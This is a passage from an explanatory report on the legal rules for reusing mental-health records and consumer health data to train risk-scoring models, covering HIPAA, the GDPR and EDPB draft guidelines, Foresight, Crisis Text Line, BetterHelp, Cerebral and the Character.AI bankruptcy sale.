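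Under the amended rules, a patient can sign one consent for all future treatment, payment and healthcare operations. A hospital or vendor that receives records under this consent can generally pass them on as HIPAA allows, but nobody may use them in legal proceedings against the patient without the patient's consent or a court order. Researchers can use records without consent if a board has waived HIPAA authorisation, but they may publish only aggregate results that identify no one. Counselling notes that a clinician keeps separately require their own consent.

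A hospital that trains a score under healthcare operations can use general psychiatric records without patients' signed consent, but usually needs that consent before an addiction programme can release its records for the same work. The protection also depends on who recorded the information. HIPAA alone usually applies when an emergency doctor notes that a patient is dependent on alcohol, but Part 2 applies as well when the addiction clinic notes it.

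If a developer leaves out the addiction clinic's records, some patients in treatment for addiction will appear in the training data without an addiction, and the model will misestimate how much addiction adds to risk. The score can also expose information the rules protect, because an alert that lists "substance dependence" among a patient's risk factors may reveal treatment the patient never agreed to disclose.

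### Europe's two requirements

The GDPR prohibits the use of health data, with listed exceptions. A hospital therefore needs one of these exceptions as well as the legal basis required for using any personal data. The exception has to justify using data that, if misused, could lead to someone losing a job or a relationship.

A public hospital that trains a suicide-risk model for research might combine its public task (the legal basis) with the exception for scientific research. A company has no public task, so it might rely on its legitimate interests, which it must balance against those of patients. According to APD's *Europe sets after six years how to reuse health data in research*, the Spanish regulator accepts legitimate interests as a basis for commercial research too. But the company also needs the research exception, which applies only where EU or national law provides for it with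 suitable safeguards. National laws differ, so a company could have a legal basis in two countries but an exception in only one.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, tried to clarify the position in its draft Guidelines 1/2026. It adopted the draft in April 2026 and took comments until late June. DLA Piper's *EDPB Guidelines on Scientific Research* (2026) dates the original announcement to about five years before adoption.

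The draft covers commercial as well as academic research, including research that uses AI. Ravia and Hammer (2026) explain in *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Processing Personal Data for Scientific Research* that the draft lists six indicative factors for deciding what counts as scientific research. In earlier guidance, the EDPB already expected a research project to follow the methodological and ethical standards of its field. A vendor has a good claim to be doing research if it follows a written protocol, gets ethics review and publishes its results, and a poor one if it keeps adjusting a live product on its customers' records with no outsider able to check the work. HARBOR would fall somewhere in between, since Siddhant published the method and results but named no ethics board.

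An organisation that collected data for one purpose must normally show that a new purpose is compatible with it, based on the link between the two, the sensitivity of the data and the possible consequences for people. The GDPR presumes that scientific research with proper safeguards is compatible, and Matheson's *EDPB publishes Draft Guidelines on processing of personal data for scientific research* identifies this presumption as one of the draft's main points. A hospital can therefore rely on the presumption to train a research model on records it collected for treatment. It still needs the exception for health data, and the presumption does not cover later uses that are not research, such as marketing.

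The presumption is weaker when the original legal basis was consent, because the patient has set the limits. Someone who agreed to sleep tracking for a study of insomnia has not agreed to help a company build a mood score. Under the EDPB's earlier guidance on consent, organisations also cannot switch to another legal basis when the consent turns out to be too narrow. A developer relying on consent should check what the form covered and, if it did not cover the new use, ask again. Clinical trials are often different, because the consent form participants sign may be an ethical requirement while the legal basis under the GDPR is something else. According to APD, the draft leaves room to reuse trial data to study other diseases, as long as the work stays scientific and keeps its safeguards.

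The largest gap in the draft EDPB guidelines is national law. Inside Privacy's *New EDPB Guidelines on the Use of Personal Data in Scientific Research* notes that the draft does not cover other EU or national laws on health data. Those laws often determine whether the research exception is available for psychiatric records. CIPL's *Response by the Centre for Information Policy Leadership* (2026) welcomes the draft but criticises "persistent fragmentation in national interpretation", which the draft can only partly fix.

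### Broad consent and dynamic consent

Researchers who do ask patients cannot always say which projects they will carry out. They can instead seek broad consent, in which a patient agrees to a field of future research. The GDPR accepts this for areas of research that follow recognised ethical standards. "Research into mood disorders" could be such an area, but "any future use" is too vague to count as specific consent.

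With dynamic consent, researchers can use a website or app to ask participants about each new project as it arises, which would have suited a long collection like PEARL. It costs more to run, and people stop reading the messages, so researchers have to decide in advance how to treat participants who don't reply. They can reasonably rely on the original broad consent if it already covered the new project, but otherwise a participant who doesn't reply has not consented.

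The US Common Rule also allows broad consent for storing and reusing identifiable records. If a patient refuses broad consent, an ethics board cannot waive consent for research on that patient's records. A hospital that never asks can still apply for a waiver covering every patient, which gives hospitals an incentive not to ask.

### Secondary use in the European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation in force since March 2025, will require hospitals and other holders of health data to make that data available for secondary use. Most of these rules apply from March 2029. Developers will need a permit from a public body, and they will have to work on the data inside a secure computing environment and take out only anonymous results. The permitted purposes include research that trains and tests algorithms. The regulation forbids using the data to set insurance terms,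 make decisions about job offers or advertise.

Patients' data will be included unless they opt out, which they can do at any time without giving a reason and can later reverse. An opt-out does not affect existing permits, so a developer who already has one can continue to use that person's data. Countries can also let public bodies use opted-out patients' records for certain important public purposes. The regulation gives the research exception a basis in EU law, which should reduce the differences between countries.

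### Foresight

Foresight, a generative model from University College London and King's College London, learns to predict the next event in a patient's medical history, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. It could in principle score the risk of a psychiatric admission. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, its training data covered about 57 million people in England and more than 10 billion events between November 2018 and December 2023. NHS England, which runs the health service, kept the data and the model inside its secure environment. It calls the data "de-identified", but they were pseudonymised, with codes in place of names and NHS numbers, and did not have to meet the US HIPAA standard for de-identification.

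The dispute in the UK, which has its own version of the GDPR, was about the purpose for which patient data could be used. The data included GP records that NHS England had collected during the pandemic for Covid-19 purposes only. HDR UK's *CCU078*, the project's public record, lists its subject as "patient trajectories across the COVID-19 pandemic". The launch announcement, NIHR Maudsley BRC's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* (2025), gave heart attacks, hospital stays and new diagnoses as examples of what the model might predict.

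Within weeks, the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners, which represent GPs, complained to NHS England that they had not known about this use of GP data. Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns* reports that their joint committee asked NHS England to stop processing the data and to refer itself to the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator. NHS England paused the project in early June 2025 while its data protection officer reviewed it.

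The two sides also disagreed about whether anyone independent had approved the model. In *NHS* (2025), an answer in the House of Lords, health minister Merron lists eight reviews of the underlying data agreement by an independent advisory group, the last in November 2022. After that, individual projects needed approval only from the research programme's own board, on which NHS England's representative had a veto. The campaign group medConfidential, in *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), dates the start of Foresight to 2023 and found no mention of it in the advisory groups' minutes. Both accounts can be true, because independent advisers had reviewed the agreement several times but probably never the plan to train a generative model on everyone's records.

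The project was still on hold in 2026. medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study* quotes an August 2026 preprint in which the researchers say they had trained several versions and run first tests, but had not asked to take any results out of the secure environment when their access stopped. medConfidential, a fierce critic of the project, reports that the Information Commissioner treated NHS England as the organisation responsible for the data and accepted that Foresight was Covid research, but found that those running the project had not followed NHS England's rules. It also reports that the team never submitted the model to the independent advisory group.

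In February 2026, ministers issued directions that let NHS England give the pandemic GP data to other research, but only to approved studies whose participants have consented, according to NHS England's *GP data for consented research service*. The service also covers people who lack capacity, if someone consulted on their behalf believes they would have wished to take part. Foresight cannot use this route because nobody asked its 57 million patients for consent.

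### Biased samples or lost trust

NHS England argues for using everyone's records on the grounds that smaller datasets often miss minority groups and rare diseases. Opt-in consent could also make a model underestimate suicide risk, if the patients most at risk are less likely to agree. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 patients will attempt suicide within a year. If half of these 200 agree to the use of their records, and 80% of the other patients do, the training data will cover 7,940 patients, 100 of whom attempt suicide. A model trained on this data would estimate the average risk at about 1.3% instead of 2%.

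A developer who knows the true rate can correct that average. It is much harder to correct for refusals by people whose warning signs differ from those of patients who consent. Patients who have been admitted involuntarily, for example, have good reason to refuse. If many do, the model will learn little about how a crisis develops in patients like them.

Opt-in consent can also bias the training data when the outcome is death. The GDPR does not protect dead people's data, and HIPAA has a lighter procedure for research on their records, so a developer could include every suicide while asking living patients for consent. The training data would then compare everyone who died by suicide with only those survivors who volunteered, and the model would partly learn how volunteers differ from other patients.

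The argument from trust starts with the quality of the records, which depends on what patients are willing to tell their doctors. In *Data sovereignty and stewardship*, Ali (2026), a GP trainee, writes that patients trust doctors with their "most intimate stories". If patients expect a company or research team to train software on those stories, some may hold back, which would make both their care and the model worse. The Royal College's chair made a similar argument about Foresight, warning that a loss of trust would undermine advances in AI (RCGP, 2025). There is little direct evidence that patients told their GPs less because of Foresight, but there is evidence that controversy makes people withdraw their data.

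Stanciuc (2026), in an article for the news site The Next Web, reports on a letter from the UK's health innovation minister. A 2021 plan to collect GP data raised the national opt-out rate from below 1% to above 5%, or more than two million people. A more recent dispute, over the US company Palantir's role in an NHS data platform, added about 60,000 opt-outs in four months, or 0.1% of the population. People who opt out in anger are not a random sample, and neither are people who decline to opt in. A health service that skips consent to get complete data can therefore lose some of that completeness if it surprises its patients.

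Even so, losing 5% of patients distorts a model far less than losing half, and the complaints about Foresight were mostly that people hadn't expected it. The doctors' bodies asked whether the project had followed proper procedures and met patients' expectations. The Royal College's chair also spoke of what patients had "given permission for", but the pandemic data had been collected without asking for individual permission. For ordinary clinical records, the better policy is to tell patients plainly about model training, honour opt-outs, and have someone independent review each model as well as the agreement behind it. The opt-out needs more than a line in a privacy notice, because people who are severely depressed or psychotic are unlikely to look for it.

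Developers should still ask patients before training a model on detailed accounts of therapy, wherever the therapist filed them. Vendors should also ask before training their own commercial products, because patients carry the privacy risk and the company keeps most of the gain. A developer with 2.96 million patients can fairly say that asking them all is impossible, but this argument weakens as the number of patients falls and doesn't hold for three.

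## Data from apps, wearables and crisis lines

Hospitals need one of HIPAA's routes because HIPAA covers them. Much of PEARL is data that consumer products also collect, such as sleep, step counts, photos and spending, but HIPAA does not cover most of the companies that make those products.

### How one sleep reading moves in and out of HIPAA

Whether HIPAA protects health information depends on who holds it, not on how sensitive it is. Congress passed the law in 1996 with insurers and healthcare providers in mind.

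Suppose a woman with bipolar disorder sleeps for only three hours one night, which can be an early sign of mania. A wristband she bought herself records this and sends the reading to the manufacturer's app, where HIPAA does not protect it. HHS (2016) guidance for app developers gives a similar example, in which a woman enters blood glucose and blood pressure readings she took at home into an app. HIPAA does not bind the developer, because it is not handling the readings for a provider or insurer.

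When a patient sends readings from her device to her psychiatric clinic, the clinic's copy becomes part of her medical record, and HIPAA protects it. The manufacturer's copy stays outside HIPAA, even if the manufacturer has agreed with the clinic to let users transmit readings. As Morgan Lewis explains, the manufacturer comes under HIPAA when the clinic hires it to collect or handle patients' data.

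A month later, she uses her right to her own record and asks the clinic to send it to a mood-tracking app of her choice. The record now contains the sleep reading, her diagnosis and her PHQ-9 totals. JD Supra reports HHS's position that HIPAA stops applying to the information once an app like this receives it at the patient's direction. The app's copy therefore has much weaker protection than the clinic's. According to Inside Privacy, if the app is independent of the clinic, neither the clinic nor its records-system supplier is liable under HIPAA for what the app does next.

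Users may not be able to tell whether HIPAA covers their data. Mondaq describes a developer that offers one version of its app through a health plan and another directly to consumers. HIPAA covers only the first version. In Europe, by contrast, the GDPR protects health data whether a hospital or an app company holds it.

Siddhant does not explain how PEARL's readings reached the research team. If the patients sent them from their own devices and MainCharacter.AI was not working for a provider or insurer, HIPAA may never have applied to the data.

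### What applies outside HIPAA

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The FTC can demand changes and, in some cases, the deletion of models trained on the data, but it generally cannot fine a company for a first offence under this power. Deception is easiest to prove when a company has made a clear promise, so companies have a reason to promise little.

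The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule requires companies outside HIPAA that keep personal health records to tell users, the FTC and sometimes the media about a breach. The amended version, FTC's *Health Breach Notification Rule* (2024), took effect on 29 July 2024. Carlton Fields' *4 Tips for Health Tech Apps* notes that the rule's definitions name sleep and mental health, and that a record qualifies if it has the technical capacity to draw information from multiple sources. A mood diary that can also import sleep readings from a wristband would probably qualify.

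According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC Finalizes Expansion of Health Breach Notification Rule's Broad Applicability* (2024), a breach under the rule includes almost any disclosure of identifiable health data without the user's authorisation, including to advertising platforms. Each violation can cost a company more than $50,000. But the rule mainly requires companies to notify people after their data have been disclosed.

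The Washington State Legislature's *Washington My Health My Data Act* (2023) applies earlier, when a company collects the data. It covers information about a person's mental and physical health, including anything a company infers from other kinds of data. A mood score calculated from spending and photo counts would therefore be health data in Washington, even though neither input is on its own.

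Under the Act, a company must either have the person's consent or show that it needs the data to provide what the person asked for. IAPP's *Washington's My Health, My Data Act* explains that sharing the data requires separate consent or the same proof of need, and that selling them requires a signed authorisation. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent. A sleep app needs a user's readings to show her how she slept, but she did not ask it to train a mood score for sale to clinics, so it would need her consent to use the readings for that.

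The Act has applied to larger businesses since March 2024 and to small ones since June 2024, and it remains in force in late 2026. The state attorney general can enforce it, and so can individuals, who may recover their legal fees and triple damages of up to $25,000, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Individuals must sue under the state's consumer protection law, which requires an injury to their business or property, so someone who is badly harmed by a leak of their mood scores but loses no money may be unable to sue.

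Nevada and Connecticut also passed rules on consumer health data in 2023, but neither state lets individuals sue under them. A user's protection can therefore depend on where she lives as well as who made her app.

### Crisis Text Line and Loris

Crisis Text Line, a US nonprofit whose volunteers answer text messages from people in distress, also scores texters' risk. Its statement *On Mental Health, Data, and Why Your Privacy Matters* describes an algorithm, informed by more than 200 million messages, that is "86% effective" at identifying texters at imminent risk so that they reach a volunteer sooner. The statement does not define "effective" or give the number of false alarms. Still, the purpose of the scoring is close to people's own purpose in texting.

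Crisis Text Line also gave conversation data to Loris, a for-profit company it had founded to make customer service software. Reierson (2024), a former volunteer who campaigns for changes to the organisation's data practices, describes how this happened in *Commentary on "Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships"*. From February 2016 to July 2017, Crisis Text Line promised researchers on its website that it would "never ever ever" share data for commercial use. It removed the promise by the end of July 2017. Loris was founded that November and received a licence to use the transcripts in January 2018, when the same person was chief executive of both organisations.

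Texters received a link to the terms of service before each conversation, and Crisis Text Line's lawyer maintained that they gave informed consent by accepting those terms. The organisation also said it had removed names, addresses, phone numbers and other identifying details, and that Loris was the only for-profit company to receive such data.

In its defence, Crisis Text Line cited earlier praise from the privacy group EPIC and a 2019 paper on its data-sharing programme for researchers. But EPIC (2022) responded that commercial use of crisis messages crossed an ethical line "regardless of how the data is processed and scrubbed". *Authors' Reply*, written later by the same team as the 2019 paper, states that the paper neither addressed nor endorsed commercial use.

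Politico reported on the arrangement on 28 January 2022, and Crisis Text Line ended it three days later. Crisis Text Line said in *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* that it had asked Loris to delete the data and that Loris had not accessed any since the beginning of 2020. danah boyd, a founding board member, wrote in *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* that the organisation had concluded it was "wrong to share texter data". In March, Brendan Carr of the Federal Communications Commission asked the FTC to investigate the organisation's consent practices, but the FTC has limited authority over nonprofits.

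Accepting the terms was not consent to the Loris arrangement. Someone texting about suicide is poorly placed to study a legal document and cannot refuse its terms without giving up the help. Any texter who had seen the website's earlier promise would also have expected no such arrangement. The editors of the journal that published the 2019 paper also write, in *Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai Controversy Highlights the Complexity of Informed Consent*, that a link to terms of service is not necessarily informed consent.

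Crisis Text Line is reasonably concerned that a long consent process could stop people from reaching a counsellor. But it could ask texters about other uses of their data after the crisis has passed, and treat silence as a refusal. Under its *Privacy Policy*, starting a conversation still counts as agreement, although texters can have their identifiable data deleted by sending "DELETE", according to Crisis Text Line's *Your Digital Rights*.

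### BetterHelp and Cerebral

BetterHelp, an online therapy company, asked new users about topics such as depression, medication and previous therapy, and told them their answers would stay private between them and their counsellor. The FTC's 2023 complaint alleged that the company gave users' data to Facebook, Snapchat, Pinterest and the advertising company Criteo. The data allegedly included email addresses, IP addresses and some questionnaire answers, such as whether a person had been in therapy before.

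According to the complaint, BetterHelp uploaded more than 7 million email addresses to Facebook, which matched over 4 million of them to its own users. BetterHelp had hashed the addresses, converting each into a fixed code, but Facebook could still identify its users by hashing their addresses in the same way and looking for identical codes. Being on the list suggested that a person had sought therapy, so the list was sensitive even if it contained no diagnoses.

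BetterHelp settled for $7.8 million in refunds and accepted a ban on sharing health data for advertising. About 800,000 people were eligible, or less than $10 each. The company did not admit wrongdoing. It called its advertising methods standard in the industry and said it had never given advertisers clients' names or clinical data from therapy sessions. That may be true, but its promise to users covered the questionnaire as well as the sessions. Given that promise, users' acceptance of a general privacy policy could not count as permission to use their data for advertising.

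Cerebral, which provides online mental health treatment and prescribes medication, sent data to LinkedIn, Snapchat and TikTok through tracking code in its website and apps. In 2023 it reported to HHS a breach affecting almost 3.2 million people. According to the FTC's 2024 complaint, the data included names, birth dates, prescription histories and insurance details. Cerebral had advertised its service as "safe, secure, and discreet" while describing the sharing in dense privacy policies. It had also mailed promotional cards without envelopes to more than 6,000 patients, whose diagnosis and treatment the wording appeared to reveal.

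The 2024 settlement banned Cerebral from using health data for most advertising. It also required the company to refund $5.1 million to customers affected by its difficult cancellation process, and imposed a $10 million penalty, of which Cerebral had to pay only $2 million because it could not afford the rest. In its breach notice, the company said that hospitals and other telehealth providers used similar tools, and that it had disabled or changed its own after discovering the problem.

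Consent is a simpler question for Cerebral than for BetterHelp, because Cerebral itself reported the incident as a HIPAA breach. HIPAA requires a signed authorisation before a provider gives patients' information to another company for marketing, and accepting a privacy policy is not enough. As both companies said, tracking tools were common on health websites. This made it less likely that users could avoid them, and it is not evidence that users had agreed to them.

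### Enforcement since 2025 and the sale of Character.AI

Recent privacy cases have mostly concerned advertising and tracking, and few have directly involved mood scores or wearables. In February 2025, a consumer brought the first known lawsuit under the Washington Act, alleging that Amazon had collected location data through code in other companies' apps. That July, the health information site Healthline agreed to pay California $1.55 million over claims that it had shared with advertisers data that suggested readers' diagnoses. In August, a California jury found Meta liable for collecting information women had entered into Flo, a period-tracking app. Usercentrics (2026), which sells consent software, notes that lawsuits under the Washington Act have so far centred on tracking technology.

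The 2026 bankruptcy of Character.AI involves mental health data more directly. Character.AI is a companion chatbot service, not a healthcare provider, and a different company from Siddhant's MainCharacter.AI. Its users have discussed self-harm and suicidal thoughts with characters that present themselves as therapists. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026) reports more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors.

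Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that the assets for sale in Character.AI's bankruptcy included chats, profiles and the risk scores the company had assigned to flagged users. The company had told users in its privacy policy that it did not sell personal information for money. It argued that the policy still allowed this kind of transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). Nguyen (2026) reports in *Keeping Kids Safe* that forty-two attorneys general objected to the sale and that the court ordered the appointment of an independent privacy ombudsman to advise it.

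Character.ai's proposed sale contract in November required a court order that would let users' chats move without their further consent. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, notes that the company's privacy assurances would expire when the sale closed. On 2 December, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winning bidder for the platform, at over $32 million. User data will move with the platform, except for under-18s' accounts and data. Character.AI denies that this is a sale to a data buyer, since the new owner will keep the service running, and says the buyer is committed to its privacy standards.

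The court has scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December 2026. Washington's Act does not require signed authorisations for a bankruptcy transfer if the buyer takes over the business and follows the Act. A clinic can also pass its records to a buyer without asking patients if the buyer is covered by HIPAA or becomes covered through the sale. For most Character.AI users, the protection of their chats and risk scores will depend largely on the court's terms and the new owner's promises.

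## Legal tests for calling health data anonymous

Crisis Text Line defended its data sharing partly by saying it had removed identifying details, and Siddhant makes a similar claim about PEARL. HIPAA does not restrict de-identified data and the GDPR does not cover anonymous data, so a developer whose data qualify can largely ignore the rules on consent, waivers and permits. HIPAA's test is a checklist or an expert's opinion, while the GDPR's is whether someone could realistically identify a person from the data, so a file that passes the HIPAA test can still fail the GDPR one.

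### Safe Harbor and Expert Determination

Safe Harbor is HIPAA's checklist. A hospital must remove 18 types of identifier, whether they belong to the patient or to the patient's relatives, employers or household members:

- names
- places smaller than a state, including street addresses, towns, counties and most postcodes
- all parts of dates except the year, and ages over 89
- phone numbers, fax numbers, email addresses, web addresses and IP addresses
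- Social Security, medical record, health plan, account, and certificate or licence numbers
- identifiers and serial numbers of vehicles and of devices
- fingerprints, voiceprints and other biometric identifiers
- full-face photographs and similar images
- any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code

The hospital can keep the first three digits of a US postcode if the area they cover has more than 20,000 people. It must reduce any date tied to a patient, such as a birth, admission or death, to the year. HHS guidance treats the month as too specific, so "March 2024" has to become "2024". Patients aged 90 or over go into a single group. The hospital may give each patient a code to find the original record later, as long as it does not derive the code from the patient's information or reveal how to reverse it.

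The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. According to HHS, knowing in general that researchers have re-identified similar data does not count as actual knowledge.

Safe Harbor is easy to apply and predictable, but it mostly does not account for what the remaining details reveal in combination. Its list of identifiers to remove does not include weight, blood results, PHQ-9 totals or spending, and it sets no minimum number of patients.

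Under the alternative, Expert Determination, someone with suitable statistical knowledge and experience must find a "very small" risk that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. The expert must document the methods and results. HHS sets no numerical limit for "very small" and requires no particular qualification.

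HHS guidance suggests that experts consider how stable a detail is, how easily others can find it linked to a name, and how well it distinguishes people. A birth date never changes and appears in public records, whereas a blood glucose reading varies and rarely leaves the healthcare system with a name attached. An expert can therefore allow some details that Safe Harbor forbids, including the dates that risk-score developers need. The result also depends on who will receive the data, which matters little under Safe Harbor.

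### The GDPR's two questions

Under the GDPR, the first question is whether information relates to a person. It can do so through its content, the purpose of using it or its effect. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (July 2026) gives the example of location data that a taxi firm collects to plan routes. The data are about cars, but they also show when drivers take breaks. Psychiatric records are an easier case because they describe the patient directly.

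The second question is whether the person is identified or identifiable. Identifying someone means distinguishing them from others in a given context, so that they can be treated differently, and it does not require a name. For example, many people on a busy street may be wearing black suits and many may be walking dogs, but if only one person is doing both, that description identifies them.

A person is identifiable only if someone could identify them by means reasonably likely to be used. For data to be anonymous, the chance of identification must be insignificant in practice, though it does not have to be zero. Cost, time, available technology and information that other people hold all count. A company that could easily hire a specialist to re-identify patients has the means to do it, even if it lacks the skill itself.

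A legal ban on re-identification can make a method of identifying patients unlikely enough to disregard, unless there is evidence that people would break the law. A promise in a contract carries less weight because the parties can change or ignore it. A data-use agreement like the one HIPAA requires for limited data sets would therefore help, but could not make data anonymous by itself. The EDPB also warns against assuming that nobody would want to identify the patients, since motives change and people sometimes recognise someone by accident.

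### *EDPS v SRB*

The leading case on identifiability involves the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, which took charge of Banco Popular Español in 2017. The SRB later collected comments from affected shareholders, replaced their names with codes and sent the comments to the accounting firm Deloitte. Its privacy statement had not mentioned Deloitte, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB should have told the shareholders about the firm. According to PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3-part framework for ad data* (2026), the EU's General Court annulled that decision in 2023 on the grounds that the comments were not personal data from Deloitte's point of view.

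On 4 September 2025, the Court of Justice accepted that the same data can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another. Pseudonymised comments might not be personal data for a recipient that has no realistic way of finding out who wrote them. But the Single Resolution Board (SRB) still had to tell people that Deloitte might receive their comments, because that duty arose when the SRB collected the comments and could identify everyone who wrote them.

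A mental health clinic that sends coded questionnaire answers to a developer must still tell patients about the developer. The clinic has to judge whether the data are anonymous from its own position when it collects them, even if the developer could never identify anyone.

The ruling does not let every vendor judge from its own position whether data are personal. Under the draft guidelines, a vendor that trains a model on a hospital's instructions must take the hospital's position, so the records are personal data for both. An independent research institute that chooses its own purposes and methods can judge the same records from its own position. Oddly, a company building its own product could therefore have fewer duties to patients than one working for their hospital. The hospital would still need a lawful ground for sending the records.

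According to the draft, the judgment also implies a limit. If a holder is reasonably likely to pass data to someone who may be able to identify the people in them, the data can become personal for the holder too. A developer that has deleted every name therefore still has to consider who will receive the data.

### Three criteria for anonymity

The draft guidelines replace an opinion from 2014, when wearables were less common and re-identification took more skill. They turn the legal test into three technical criteria, which apply to each person's whole record. A record means all the values known to relate to one person, even if they fill many rows of a table.

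**No Record Isolation.** The data must not contain a combination of values that is unique to one person. PPC Land describes an EDPB example in which a table lists five patients by sex, date of birth, postcode and autoimmune disease. The table fails because each patient's combination is different. Longer records are more likely to be unique.

**No Linkage.** Nobody should be able to match a record, with certainty or high likelihood, to a record of the same person in another dataset. In the draft's example, a board game shop removes customers' names from its sales data, but customers also list their games on a public website. The shop's data fail the test if someone can match a customer's sales records to that customer's public list. Data are more likely to pass if nobody has recorded the same information elsewhere.

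Under the **no inference** test, nobody should be able to draw a specific and meaningful conclusion from the data. A specific conclusion is about one identifiable person. To be meaningful, it must also be able to affect that person's rights or interests, and depend on the data rather than on general knowledge.

The last criterion requires separating what data reveal about one patient from what they reveal about people in general, and the draft suggests doing this by comparing two versions of the data. Let D be the original data and D′ the same data without John Smith's record. Let A be the process meant to anonymise the data, so the released versions are A(D) and A(D′). An inference about Smith depends on his record if someone can make it from A(D) but not from A(D′), and does not depend on it if they can make it equally well from either release.

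Suppose data from 10,000 patients show that several nights of very short sleep often precede mania. A clinician could use this pattern to draw a sensitive conclusion about a new patient, but that would not make the data fail the No Inference test, because she was never in them. The data would fail if someone could learn from their release that a particular participant had been manic in a particular month, since that conclusion depends on the participant's own record.

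A dataset can also fail the criterion if someone can work out that a particular person was in it. Discovering that a colleague's record is in a file of psychiatric patients reveals something sensitive, even without the scores. The draft applies the same reasoning to AI models trained on personal data, which can sometimes reveal their training examples.

### The contextual and simplified approaches

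Developers can apply the criteria in two ways. In the contextual approach, they assess separately what each possible holder of the data could realistically do. This follows the legal test closely, but developers who overlook one holder's abilities may wrongly conclude that data are anonymous. In the simplified approach, they ignore differences between holders and assess whether re-identification is possible at all. This is more cautious, but developers may protect data that are legally anonymous for some holders. They can start with the simplified approach and use the contextual one to examine any weakness they find.

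In the draft's main example of the contextual approach, a research institute holds a table of diagnoses with each patient's sex, year of birth and shortened postcode. The institute has deleted the original records, strictly controls access and keeps no list of participants. It still considers staff, accidental recipients, hackers and public authorities as possible holders of the table. It leaves out patients' friends and relatives because a leak is unlikely to reach them, although they could use the details in the table to identify someone they knew had taken part.

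That assumption is reasonable for a locked table but could be dangerous for psychiatric data on a website. The person most interested in a patient's record may be a former partner or an employer, who may already know a good deal about the patient.

### When data fail a criterion

Data that pass all three criteria count as anonymous. Data that fail one need further analysis.

If a record is unique, the developer has to ask whether anyone could use that uniqueness to single out the person behind it. PPC Land describes the draft's example of a cinema survey with 30 free-text questions. Almost every set of answers is unique, but the survey can still be anonymous because nothing connects the answers to an identifiable customer.

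If someone can link a record to another dataset, the developer must check whether the combined information identifies the person. If it doesn't identify them directly, the developer tests the combined data against all three criteria again.

Failing No Inference is harder to excuse, because a specific inference already concerns an identifiable person. The remaining argument is that a particular holder of the data could not draw that inference. In one example, only people who can get an internal company report can combine it with a published total to calculate an engineer's salary.

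If one person in a dataset remains identifiable, the whole dataset counts as personal data unless the developer handles that person's data separately. A re-identification method counts as successful even if it works on only one person, provided the attacker can tell which result is right.

### Criticism of the draft

Law firms that advise businesses have generally welcomed a test that depends on who holds the data, but they think parts of the draft are too strict. Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) warns that companies may have to revisit existing arrangements because of the rule for vendors, the evidence needed to rely on a legal ban and the limited value of contracts. Slaughter and May's *Anonymous to whom* raises similar points about vendors and legal bans.

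Others find the draft unclear. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) notes that data meeting all three criteria are presumed anonymous in one passage, but only "may be" anonymous in another. *Context Is Not a Loophole* supports judging anonymity in context but argues that the draft leaves "too much operational uncertainty". This complaint is fair for small developers, because the contextual approach requires them to predict what hackers, foreign governments and future recipients could do, and the draft gives no numerical threshold for an insignificant risk.

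Privacy-minded critics worry more about people whom companies can single out without knowing their names. At an event before the EDPB (2026) wrote its draft, some participants wanted it to reconsider singling out as a criterion, while others insisted that online identifiers are personal data because advertisers can use them to target individuals. In the draft, the EDPB agrees with the second group about advertising but does not treat every unique record as personal data. *Anonymisation After SRB* welcomes that choice, arguing that singling out should not be a "magic word" that ends the analysis.

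Both sides have a point, but psychiatric data call for more caution than a cinema survey. A developer who wrongly treats personal data as anonymous may expose a patient's history of mania, and cannot recall copies others have already downloaded. That harm is worse than the time and money lost by wrongly treating anonymous data as personal.

The EDPB took comments on the draft until 30 October 2026, and the text may still change. Developers who assessed their data under the 2014 opinion before the draft appeared do not have to repeat the assessment, although the EDPB recommends regular reviews.

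### The attempt to redefine personal data

In November 2025, while the regulators were writing their guidelines, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR, which the guidelines interpret, and other digital laws. One amendment would have stated that information is not personal data for an organisation that has no reasonably likely means of identifying the person. Another clause added that information would not become personal for that organisation merely because a later recipient could identify the person.

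The Commission presented this as writing the SRB ruling into law. In February 2026 the EDPB and the EDPS objected that it went further than the ruling, under which data can become personal when a holder makes them available to someone who can identify the people they describe. They also wanted the definition to "say what personal data is, instead of what it is not", as IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* reports. The objection is strong for health data because, under the Commission's clause, a company that had deleted its patients' names could have argued that publishing the rest was outside the GDPR, even if some readers could recognise the patients.

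In early 2026, member states removed the new definition from their first compromise text. EDRi, a European digital rights group, welcomed the change in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In comments to the Council of the EU (2026), where member states negotiate EU laws, Austria supported keeping the old definition, but Sweden wanted to continue work on a new one.

Part of the Commission's idea later returned in a narrower form. *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* (Tar, 2026) describes a September text under which pseudonymised data would not be personal for an organisation that could not identify the individual. The general definition of personal data would stay the same.

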